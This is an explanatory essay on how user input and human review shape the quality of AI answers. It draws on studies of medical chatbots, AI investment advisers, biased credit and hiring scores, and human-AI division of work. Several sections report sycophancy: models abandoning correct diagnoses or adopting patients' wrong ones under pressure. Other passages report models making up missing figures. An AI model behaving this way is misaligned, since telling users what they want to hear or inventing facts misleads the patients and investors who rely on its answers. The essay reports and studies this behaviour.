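A model trained on sound data can still give a poor answer because of how someone asks. The user may leave out a fact, build the question around the answer they expect, state an opinion, or keep objecting until the model changes its answer. None of this alters the model itself, so someone else could get a better answer from it.

Missing facts and leading questions cause different kinds of error. If 100 people with the same dangerous headache each forget to tell a chatbot a different detail, its answers will contain random error. If all 100 ask whether it could be stress, the answers will lean towards stress, which is input bias. Missing facts can also cause bias if people tend to leave out the same ones, for example because most patients play down their pain.

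### Chatbots and the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They had to choose a level of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups used chatbots, running GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website.

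When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did significantly better, at 47% according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* The models alone chose the right service 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group. So the chatbots did not produce even augmentation, and they left people worse at naming the condition.

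Bean and colleagues also checked whether a relevant condition came up anywhere in each conversation, which gives a rough idea of where the models' knowledge was lost:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one at the end | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

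On average, the loss was about 26 percentage points before the right condition reached the user and at least another 34 afterwards. How people used the replies accounted for more of the loss than what they typed.

What people typed still mattered. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. In nine of those, the user never added any symptoms. But the models also made mistakes with the information they had. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the scenario. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two people with the same symptoms of bleeding on the brain. The chatbot correctly sent the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" to hospital, but told the other, who wrote of a "terrible" headache, to lie down in a dark room. Doctors recognise "worst headache ever" as a warning sign, but a patient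 has no reason to know that the wording matters.

The chatbots' replies were hard to interpret partly because they mixed right and wrong suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One of the researchers, a family doctor, adds in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that people didn't always notice or remember the right diagnosis when the chatbot mentioned it.

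### Do newer models close the gap?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNA, in *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, that the company's current models answer health questions significantly better. Even so, users may not benefit much, because the models in the study could already answer most of the scenarios correctly, and their scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them.

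Newer models seem to handle patients' wording well, provided the message includes the relevant facts. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, took 60 cases from a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, and rewrote them in patients' language without adding or removing facts. They gave both versions to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked how urgently each patient needed care. The models were right 81.8% of the time with the original wording and answer format. With the patients' wording, they were right 78.7% of the time when they answered freely and 84.4% when they had to choose one of four letters. Patients' wording therefore probably explains little of the 26-point loss in the Nature Medicine study, although real messages are messier than these rewrites.

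Missing facts are harder to deal with because the model has to ask for them. Patients can supply a lot when a doctor asks. In a 1975 outpatient study, doctors had already reached the diagnosis they eventually accepted in 66 of 80 new cases after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues cite that study in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), where they tested whether current chatbots ask questions before they advise. They sent four vague opening messages to three models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One message came from a patient who was vomiting and suspected food poisoning, but had diabetes and had skipped insulin.

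In 9 of 12 runs, the first reply offered home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers instructed the models to ask first, this happened in none of the 12. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. The test was small, and the researchers picked messages that would look harmless, so 9 in 12 is not an estimate of how often this happens in everyday use.

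Asking more questions isn't enough if they are the wrong ones. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and GPT-4o questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The physicians correctly diagnosed 48% of the cases and GPT-4o 28%, even though the physicians needed fewer exchanges. Part of that gap may come from how they interpreted the answers rather than what they asked.

A trial reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* suggests that structured questions help people choose the right level of care. People who used Ada, a symptom app that asks a series of questions, chose correctly 64.5% of the time, up from 53.2% before they used it. People who used ChatGPT stayed at about 54%. But those who were wrong at first and got correct advice from Ada switched to the right answer in only 37% of cases, so well-designed questions did not ensure that people followed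 the advice.

### Leading questions

Some participants in Bean and colleagues' study asked questions that suggested an answer, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress. In 2025 Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky reported 21 experiments on this habit, with Google, ChatGPT and other tools. People worded their searches to fit what they already believed, and the narrow results limited how far they changed their minds. Tools that returned broader results changed people's beliefs more. The experiments measured beliefs, not the accuracy of the answers, so we can't tell from them how much a one-sided question lowers the quality of an answer.

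*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) does measure the effect of a leading remark. It tested the tool on 60 cases, each in 16 versions. In half of the versions, a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where doctors would accept either of two levels of urgency, the remark raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. It had no significant effect in cases with a single right answer.

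Of the 32 recommendations that changed when the remark was present, 30 stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable, so the remark did little harm here. It made the answers less stable, but the evidence that it biased them towards reassurance is weak. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and the 40 include eight that happened without the remark.

### Stating a diagnosis and sticking to it

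Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and raters may encourage it. To measure sycophancy, researchers have to keep the facts the same and change only what the user claims.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 written cases. Each model read the case and listed its most likely diagnoses. Another AI, playing the patient, then insisted over three messages on a particular wrong diagnosis without adding any symptoms. By the end, the models ranked the patient's diagnosis first in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% of those where it was a plausible alternative to the right one.

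These are the results for plausible but wrong diagnoses. The loss of accuracy comes from the cases based on medical licensing questions, while the other column covers all the cases:

| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 31.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.2% | About 22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.2% | About 22 |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 17.1 |
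| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | About 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.9% | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | About 12 |

The models from 2026 (the last three rows) lost less accuracy than the older ones, but a loss of 12 points is still large when the patient has supplied no new evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were also the least likely to adopt the patient's diagnosis, at 10.7% and 15.7%. When the patient claimed to have a disease that the researchers had made up, Sonnet 5 never agreed and Luna agreed 2.8% of the time, compared with 50% for Gemma.

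Much of that loss did not come from models agreeing with the patient. GPT-5.6 Luna often replaced its first diagnosis with one nobody had suggested. When the simulated patient in a separate condition expressed mild doubt without naming a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations. Llama-3.1-8B gave up 93.5% of the diagnoses it had rated with the highest confidence. An objection can therefore lower accuracy without biasing the answer towards the user's belief.

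A model can reasonably change its answer sometimes when a patient claims to have a certain disease. The patient may have heard it from a doctor, so the first mention could be weak evidence, but repeating it adds nothing. The experiment probably overstates how often real people would change a model's answer, since few will argue for three rounds. Its patients were also simulated, and Bean and colleagues found that simulated users were a poor guide to real ones, identifying a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Manoranjan and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

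Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found much lower rates with 500 factual medical questions and five openly available models. The models gave a wrong answer that agreed with the user's false claim 2.53% of the time when the claim was in the opening question, and switched to agree with it 6.99% of the time when the user made it only after a correct answer. Aaron Fanous and colleagues (2025) found somewhat more sycophancy when the claim came first, so it isn't clear that making the claim later is generally worse.

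The models also changed a correct answer more often when the user claimed to be a physician (9.0% of objections) than when the user was a layperson (5.1%). Invented sources in the opening question made the models more likely to agree with the false claim, but invented sources presented after a correct answer made them less likely to change it. The models' written reasoning suggests that they examined the fake evidence more closely once they had answered.

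These rates are hard to compare with the 23.2% in Manoranjan and colleagues' experiment, where the patient objected three times and the model had to make a diagnosis rather than recall a fact. Ping and colleagues also found that sycophancy varied more between questions than between models, so the same model can look much better or worse depending on which questions a test includes. Outside medicine, Ivo Petrov and colleagues asked models in 2025 to prove mathematical statements that the researchers had altered to be false. GPT-5, the best model they tested, accepted the false statement 29% of the time.

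### When users improve the answer

A model that never changed its answer would also ignore users who were right. Fanous and colleagues challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. In 43.5% of cases the challenge turned a wrong answer into a right one, and in 14.7% it turned a right answer into a wrong one. The researchers counted both as sycophancy, but the first helps the user. They knew the right answers, so they could argue for them whenever the model was wrong. Real users will sometimes argue for a wrong answer, so their objections will do less good. Bean and colleagues saw members of the public steer a chatbot away from its errors, but did not measure how often.

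Adding facts to a question produces the clearest measured gain in accuracy. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote each scenario in two forms, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that also included findings such as blood tests and vital signs. In cases with a single right answer, the findings raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. The comparison doesn't show how many users would supply these findings, and few people at home have blood test results to type in.

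The gain was largest for minor illness. With symptoms alone, the tool recommended a doctor for 95.3% of patients who could safely have stayed at home. With the findings added, this fell to 34.4%. For example, the tool no longer recommended a visit for a sore throat when it was given a negative throat swab. The findings did not help in emergencies. The tool underestimated the urgency in 56.2% of cases with them and 46.9% without, though this difference could easily be due to chance. The emergencies also covered only asthma and a complication of diabetes.

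Users can also fill gaps when a model asks them to. In a small study in *Reasoning While Asking* (2026), eight people worked with models on arithmetic problems that lacked a necessary number. A model trained to ask for missing information got 57.9% right, compared with 47.4% for a standard model, which often made up the number instead.

People who know the subject may gain much more than the public did. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Their training may have helped them give the model the relevant findings and recognise a good suggestion, both of which members of the public found difficult. The comparison shows augmentation but does not test for synergy.

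## Is bias at the input more damaging than error at the output?

Bias at the input is more damaging by some measures and much less damaging by others. The first argument that it is worse is that one biased label can lower the score of every restaurant owner the model assesses. A reviewer who opens one file at a time sees only a slightly low score, which looks normal. If the bank trains its next model on the resulting refusals, the bias can pass into that model.

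Several writers make parts of this argument. In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil describes a student with bipolar disorder who failed a supermarket's personality test and then failed similar tests at other employers. A prejudiced manager would have kept him out of only one job. In 2021 Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people who build AI for areas such as health and credit. Of these, 92% had experienced a "data cascade", in which a problem with the data caused further problems later. The interviews were about data, so we can't tell from them whether errors at the output do more damage.

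*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a loop in which data feeds a model, the model guides an agent, and the agent's actions produce new data. Failures can spread between parts of this loop. This supports the worry about feedback, but it applies equally to a wrong action whose results become training data.

### The same errors counted in different ways

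Suppose a bank scores 10,000 applicants, of whom 2,000 own restaurants. In one case, a biased label lowers every restaurant owner's score by 5 points, and the other 8,000 scores are correct. In the other case, the scores are unbiased, but each contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points.

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60. For simplicity, assume that each one-point band of true scores near that cut-off contains 200 applicants, 40 of whom own restaurants.

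| | Biased label | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the gap between the groups' average scores | 5 points | About 0.1 points |
| Total squared error | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 200 | About 800 |
| Restaurant owners wrongly refused | 200 | About 80 |

Random errors largely cancel out within each group. The gap they leave between the two averages has a standard deviation of

5 × √(1/2,000 + 1/8,000) = 0.125 points

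so it is typically about 0.1 points in size. Total squared error gives the opposite ranking, because errors of around 5 points affect all 10,000 applicants instead of 2,000. The label would have to be off by more than 11 points to produce the larger total.

The biased label leads the bank to wrongly refuse the 200 restaurant owners whose true scores are between 60 and 65. Random errors have an average size of about 4 points, so they put about 800 people on the wrong side of the cut-off, half of them refused and half approved. Random errors are therefore the bigger problem for a bank that counts its mistakes, but restaurant owners are more likely to be wrongly refused because of the label (one in ten) than because of random error (one in 25).

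The difference grows when people apply more than once. Suppose a restaurant owner with a true score of 62 applies to five lenders. If all five use models trained on the same biased label, she scores 57 with each and gets no loan. If each lender makes its own random errors, any one of them has about a 34% chance of refusing her, but the chance that all five do is 0.5%. This advantage disappears if the lenders all buy her score from the same company, because a random error in that score then affects all five decisions.

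Feedback could make a bias grow or shrink. If each new model multiplies the bias in its training data by g, a bias of b points becomes b × gᵗ after t rounds. After five rounds, the label's 5-point bias would grow to about 12 points if g were 1.2, or shrink to about 1.6 if g were 0.8. Glickman and Sharot's face-judging model multiplied the bias in its training labels by five in one round, but those labels were unusually noisy, so that figure is a poor guide to models in normal use.

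Bias is easier to repair than random error, if someone finds it. An auditor with a trustworthy measure of the true scores can compare the two groups' averages, discover the 5-point gap and correct 2,000 scores at once. Obermeyer and colleagues similarly reduced bias by changing the label from cost to illness. Random errors have no single correction, so reducing them takes better information about each applicant. But a bank that refuses most restaurant owners may lack a trustworthy measure of their true scores, because of the selective labels problem.

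The label does more damage on some measures because its error is systematic, but reviewers can be just as consistently biased. To show that the input matters more, we would need evidence that people do more harm when they steer an AI than when they choose among its answers, or that reviewers fail to catch biased recommendations.

### Investors who steered an AI adviser

In a May 2026 study, Austin Moss, Jacqueline Wegner and Sarah Zechman observed people at both the input and the output of the same process. Swedroe describes the results in *AI Meets DIY*. The data came from a US investment adviser whose customers build portfolios by chatting with an AI, which ran on ChatGPT models that have since been replaced. Between February and June 2024, investors held 3,141 conversations and the AI recommended 4,535 portfolios. Investors put money into about 10% of those portfolios.

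Moss and colleagues judged the portfolios by their Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on a safe investment) / standard deviation of returns

A portfolio that returns 8% a year when safe investments return 3%, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a ratio of 0.50.

Over the following two quarters, each additional message from the investor was associated with a 2.1% lower Sharpe ratio, and naming a particular stock was associated with a 9.5% lower one. In the example, a 9.5% reduction would lower the ratio from 0.50 to about 0.45. The ratio was lower because risk was higher, not because returns were lower, so the example's return would stay at 8% while its standard deviation rose from 10% to about 11%.

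Investors seem to have steered the AI towards stocks that had recently done well and towards holding fewer stocks. They also pushed for specific picks without information that justified the extra risk. When a conversation produced several portfolios, the last one consistently did worse than the first.

Letting investors choose among the portfolios didn't help either. The portfolios they bought had lower Sharpe ratios than those they passed over, again because they were riskier without returning more. Investors were more likely to buy when the conversation ended during market hours, when they had named a stock, and when the AI's tone was optimistic, none of which indicates a better portfolio. An optimistic tone raised the odds of buying by 43.2% compared with a neutral one. If 10% of investors would buy after a neutral tone, about 14% would buy after an optimistic one.

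More sophisticated investors did no worse when they named a stock, perhaps because they had better reasons for naming it. But sending extra messages and choosing among portfolios were associated with lower ratios for them, much as they were for other investors.

All of these are associations. An investor who had already decided to take more risk may write more messages to get it. Comparing the first and last portfolios in one conversation controls for lasting differences between investors, but an investor may still change his mind about risk during the conversation. The ratio also covers only the portfolio from the app, and a person who keeps most of her savings in a broad index fund might reasonably use the app for a few risky stocks.

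The AI's first suggestion can also be biased. *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) collected daily stock recommendations from several language models. The models recommended undiversified portfolios that leaned towards large companies and recent winners, and chose stocks mainly by how much media attention the companies got. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026) notes that the requests resembled those an ordinary investor would make. Some of the return chasing that Moss and colleagues attribute to investors may therefore come from the AI, although the adviser in their study used older models and its own software.

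The study also can't show which stage does more harm, because its measures of the two have no common unit. It measures steering by the change in the Sharpe ratio for each message, and selection by comparing the portfolios investors bought with those they ignored. The stages overlap too. Naming a stock raised the odds of buying by 35.5%, so part of the harm at the selection stage began with the request.

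An experiment could separate the effects of human bias at the input and human error at the output. It would randomly assign investors either to steer the AI or to receive its first portfolio. Within each group, a random half would choose what to buy, while the other half would automatically buy what the AI recommended. Comparing the four groups would show how much human involvement at each stage reduces returns, and whether involvement at one stage makes the losses from the other worse.

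### Do reviewers catch a biased recommendation?

Bias at the input would matter less if reviewers caught most biased recommendations. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

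The researchers asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train AI models to predict who would be a good worker or borrower. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left both out. Between June and August 2023, the professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with help from the generic AI, the fair AI or neither. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

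The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, and their review did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. This happened even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed plus signs beside "male" and minus signs beside "female". Reviewers may therefore leave a bias in place even when they can see it.

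They may have had a financial reason to do so. The generic models were right about 91% of the time in the researchers' checks, compared with 84.5% for the fair ones, so a professional who wanted to earn more had some reason to follow a generic model. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. The experiment is better evidence of what reviewers do under such incentives than of whether they can recognise discrimination.

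It also tested the effect of fixing the input. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones, and the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices just as much with an AI as without one. Removing gender from the model therefore reduced a bias that human review had failed to reduce, but removing nationality bias from the model left the reviewers' own bias in place. This study comes closer than the investing study to comparing bias at the input with error at the output, but it compares remedies rather than the damage each does.

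Kaya and Bogers cite earlier work with a similar result, in which people chose from lists of candidates that an AI had balanced for gender. The balancing reduced gender bias for some occupations, but the bias persisted for occupations where people had strong preferences.

Other reviewers showed such a preference only when the AI was biased. In 2025 Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations with a simulated AI. The candidates were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the researchers controlled the quality of their résumés. People with no AI, or with an unbiased one, chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people chose candidates from that group up to 90% of the time. Some followed the AI's recommendations even though they thought they were poor.

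Since the candidates were about equally qualified, following the AI didn't lead to a worse hire in any single case, and a reviewer who sees only one choice has nothing to correct. The harm appears only over many choices, which is the best argument that case-by-case review will miss input bias.

Two studies of people doing their real jobs point the other way. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI recommended candidates, and recruiters could look at the list or skip it and search for themselves. A ratio of 1 would mean that women were as likely as men to be selected:

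| | Women's selection rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI's list | 0.85 |

Recruiters chose when to look at the list, often based on how difficult the job seemed or which industry it was in. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may therefore come from differences between the jobs. The comparison with the AI is stronger because it uses the same jobs. On the 37,070 vacancies for which recruiters looked at the list, the AI's top recommendations alone would have given a ratio of 0.71, compared with the recruiters' 0.85.

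The improvement came partly from recruiters rejecting some of the AI's suggestions and partly from the searches they did afterwards. The ratio was 0.79 among candidates they contacted from the AI's list and 0.88 among those they found afterwards. Recruiters could not see candidates' names, photos or genders, so they can't have just counted the women on the list. They may have noticed relevant experience that the model undervalued. Lists with a higher ratio did not get fewer positive replies from candidates, so there was no sign that fairness made the matches worse.

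Neither ratio alone measures discrimination, though, because Kaya and Bogers compare the selected candidates with everyone who had a CV available, whatever their occupation. A portal that advertised many jobs for electricians would have a low ratio even if it treated women and men in that trade identically. The change from 0.71 to 0.85 is still meaningful because the vacancies are the same.

The other study concerns the child-welfare score in Allegheny County, where screeners had been less likely to follow faulty scores. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of decisions on which reports to investigate. If the algorithm had decided alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for White children. When workers decided, the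 gap was 9 points. Workers told the researchers that they considered the whole situation and made allowances for what the algorithm could not account for.

The county never let the algorithm decide alone, so the 20-point gap comes from a simulation. The main result held when the researchers repeated their analysis on an updated dataset from the county. A smaller gap does not show that the workers investigated the right families, because they could have narrowed it either by missing children in danger or by leaving harmless families alone.

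The screeners and recruiters had information that the participants in the two experiments lacked. Screeners had the call and the family's records, and recruiters had a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The professionals in Italy and Germany saw the same six facts about each applicant as the AI did. Extra information probably helps reviewers correct a bias, as it seemed to help the better bail judges, but it isn't always enough. The doctors who could consult patients' records removed very little of the hospital algorithm's bias.

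### Harm that begins at the output

Output errors can also be skewed in one direction. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most language models in a study recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did, but the extra caution barely reduced long-term volatility. Portfolio Adviser's *AI investment advice could reduce returns by £42k* reports that the most cautious set-up would turn £100,000 into an estimated £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 for the average human recommendation.

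That gap comes from growth of about 3.2% a year instead of 4.3%. Few customers would notice the difference in any one year, and any single cautious recommendation could be right for a nervous client. The error repeats, leans one way and looks normal, which are the same features that are supposed to make input bias so dangerous. The amounts are projections, and fees for human advisers would offset much of the advantage of using them.

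It is hard to say where this caution comes from. It may come from the input, if raters preferred cautious answers during training, or from the product's setup, if a company added an instruction to avoid risky advice. A systematic error at the output usually has an earlier cause, so the more causes we trace to the input, the more damage the input will appear to do, even though customers lose the same amount of money wherever the error began.

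A single output error can also be too large or too fast for anyone to undo. Darapaneni and colleagues list the US trading firm Knight Capital among their examples of failures. On 1 August 2012, its automated trading system sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Staff had failed to install new software on one of the system's servers. The system was not a modern AI and had not been trained on biased data.

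A rough way to compare such cases is

expected damage = n × (1 − c) × h

Here n is the number of errors, c is the share that someone catches in time, and h is the average harm from each error that gets through, after any compensation or repair. Suppose a biased label would cost 2,000 customers $50 each, but reviewers catch 5% of the cases in time. The damage is $95,000. Then suppose an AI agent sends four payments of $50,000 to the wrong accounts, and reviewers stop two of them. If the bank can't recover the other two, it loses $100,000, so these four output errors do slightly more damage than the 2,000 errors from the biased label.

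Reviewers are also more likely to notice a wrong payment than a slightly low score. If they stopped three of the four payments, the loss would fall to $50,000 and the biased label would be more damaging. Which problem is worse depends on how well the organisation checks for each, so biased scores may become the bigger problem for a company that has improved its review of large payments.

### Biased requests that did little harm

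Some biased inputs do not change an AI's answer. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested whether investors who were already keen on a fraudulent scheme could get an AI to drop its warnings. Across 3,360 conversations covering seven language models and 12 investments, the investors' enthusiasm did not suppress warnings of fraud and may have slightly increased them. Models reversed their endorsement in fewer than three in 1,000 observations.

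In the medical experiments, by contrast, many models gave up a correct diagnosis when a simulated patient kept insisting on another. Obvious signs of fraud may leave less room for doubt than an uncertain diagnosis, though the tasks also differ in other ways. Together, the results suggest that the harm from a user's bias may vary by task, from almost no effect to a ruined answer.

Other input biases do affect an AI's output but are easy to remove. In a survey experiment, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) compared the portfolios that professional advisers and language models recommended for the same clients. Human advisers tended to recommend portfolios like their own, although older and more experienced advisers did so less. Portfolio Adviser reports that an AI avoided this once the researchers removed the adviser's personal details from its prompt. Nobody can remove a human adviser's preferences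 in the same way, so this bias was easier to fix in the AI's input than in the human's advice.

MIT Sloan describes research by Taha Choukhmane and co-authors in which more structured prompts improved the financial advice from AI chatbots. Even with these prompts, the chatbots often recommended too little rebalancing. Rebalancing means selling some of the investments that have grown most to restore the planned mix. Without it, a portfolio that starts with 60% in shares may drift to 75% after several good years, leaving its owner with more risk than she wanted.

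Errors at the input and output can also compound. Takayanagi (2025) studied people who discussed investments with an AI adviser that had to infer their preferences. Investors misunderstood some financial concepts, and the model made things up. For one type of investor, these problems together left accuracy close to chance.

A simple case shows why it can be impossible to divide the blame between input and output. Suppose an investor describes her needs to an AI so that it can choose between two funds. Her description points to the right fund 80% of the time, and the AI interprets descriptions correctly 80% of the time. She ends up with the right fund 68% of the time, including 4% in which the two mistakes cancel out. Perfecting either her description or the AI's interpretation would raise this to 80%, a gain of 12 points. Perfecting the other as well would add 20 points, so whichever problem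 is fixed second will appear more damaging.

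## Which ways of involving people raise quality?

In most of the experiments so far, a person sees an AI's recommendation and decides whether to follow it. A loan officer could instead decide only some of the applications, give an opinion without seeing the model's, or audit a sample of the model's decisions. Dividing cases between people and the AI and combining their separate answers have the best results, although many of these results come from calculations on past cases rather than from people at work.

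### Dividing the work

Suppose the invented bank sorts its 100 old applications into three kinds and counts the correct decisions:

| Applications | Model alone | Officers alone |
|---|---|---|
| 60 routine | 57 | 42 |
| 20 with unusual accounts | 11 | 17 |
| 20 from new businesses | 12 | 11 |
| All 100 | 80 | 70 |

If officers decide the applications with unusual accounts and the model decides the rest, the bank gets 86 right. Officers who saw the model's recommendation on every file got only 76. With the applications divided this way, nobody has to work out whether to trust the model on a particular one.

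Learning to defer means training an AI to make this split itself. The AI learns from past cases that record both the right answer and the answer a person gave. It then hands a case over if

P(person right) − k > P(AI right)

where k is the cost of the person's time as a share of the cost of a wrong answer. In an experiment in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), k was 0.05. At that price, the bank's officers would still get the unusual accounts, because 0.85 − 0.05 is more than 0.55. They would not get the new businesses. The model is often wrong about those, but the officers are wrong slightly more often. A simpler rule that handed over every case the model was unsure about would send them both kinds, and the bank would get 85 right.

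The same experiment used small photos that real people had labelled. The researchers used the labels to simulate three experts, each good at recognising four of ten kinds of object. The method learned to send photos to the more suitable experts.

In 2022 Andreas Fügener and colleagues had people and an AI classify images. Together they outperformed the AI alone when the AI chose which images to pass to people, but not when people chose which to pass to the AI, because people were poor judges of which images they would get wrong. In a 2023 experiment with 196 people, Patrick Hemmer and colleagues found that participants performed better and were more satisfied when an AI chose which images to give them.

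Also in 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues tested a system called CoDoC on past mammograms from the UK. CoDoC decides whether to rely on an AI's reading or leave the case to clinicians. Compared with the usual double reading, it would have cut false alarms by 25% and clinicians' work by 66% without missing more cancers. The radiologists had read these mammograms as part of a normal mix, so we don't know how well they would do if they saw only the cases CoDoC left to them.

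Dividing the work has drawbacks too. The bank needs a record of how officers decide without help, which it may not have if they have used the model for years. The split also becomes outdated when people learn, tire or leave, a problem that *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses. And nobody checks the AI's share of the cases, so its mistakes there go uncorrected.

### Pooling separate answers

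In pooling, the person and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer, and a formula combines the two. In 2022 Mark Steyvers and colleagues pooled answers from people and image-recognition programs. Combining a person with a program could beat combining two people or two programs, even if one side was less accurate, as long as the gap in accuracy was small enough. The more alike their mistakes were, the smaller the gap had to be. Including people's confidence in their answers improved the results further.

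Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used the same approach in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, the study that showed doctors often know what language models miss. They combined 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians with the five models' lists. Each diagnosis on a list gets a score equal to the weight of the list's source divided by the diagnosis's rank. The weights depend on how accurate each source was on a separate set of cases.

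Suppose a doctor with a weight of 1 lists a blood clot first and pneumonia second, while a model with a weight of 1.2 lists pneumonia first and heart failure second. Pneumonia scores 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, the clot 1.0 and heart failure 0.6, so pneumonia comes first.

The mixed groups outperformed single physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models. Few of the trials with doctors using AI achieved this kind of synergy. The five models together were more accurate than 85% of the physicians, but adding even one physician could still help. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases.

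The models date from 2023 and 2024, and adding people helped the weakest ones most, so the gain may be smaller with current models. Pooling also saves no time, because the doctor must finish a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. To set the weights, a hospital needs cases with known answers. But a formula uses the same weights in every case, whereas the kidney specialists who saw GPT-5's suggestions rejected more than half of the good ones.

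### Answering before seeing the AI

If a person has to make the final decision, the AI's interface can at least make them think first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces this idea, called cognitive forcing, to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments.

The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). It asked 199 online workers to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a substitute. Some worked alone. Others saw suggestions and explanations from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. A third set of conditions added forcing, so that people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, ask for it with a click, or wait for it. These are the shares of questions on which people found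 the right ingredient:

| | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, though people without AI still did far better on those. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first.

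Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that forcing lowered people's accuracy by about five points on questions the AI got right. On those rough figures, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 80% of the time.

Users also rated the system as more complex when it used forcing. On the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its substitute, forcing significantly helped only people who enjoy mental effort.

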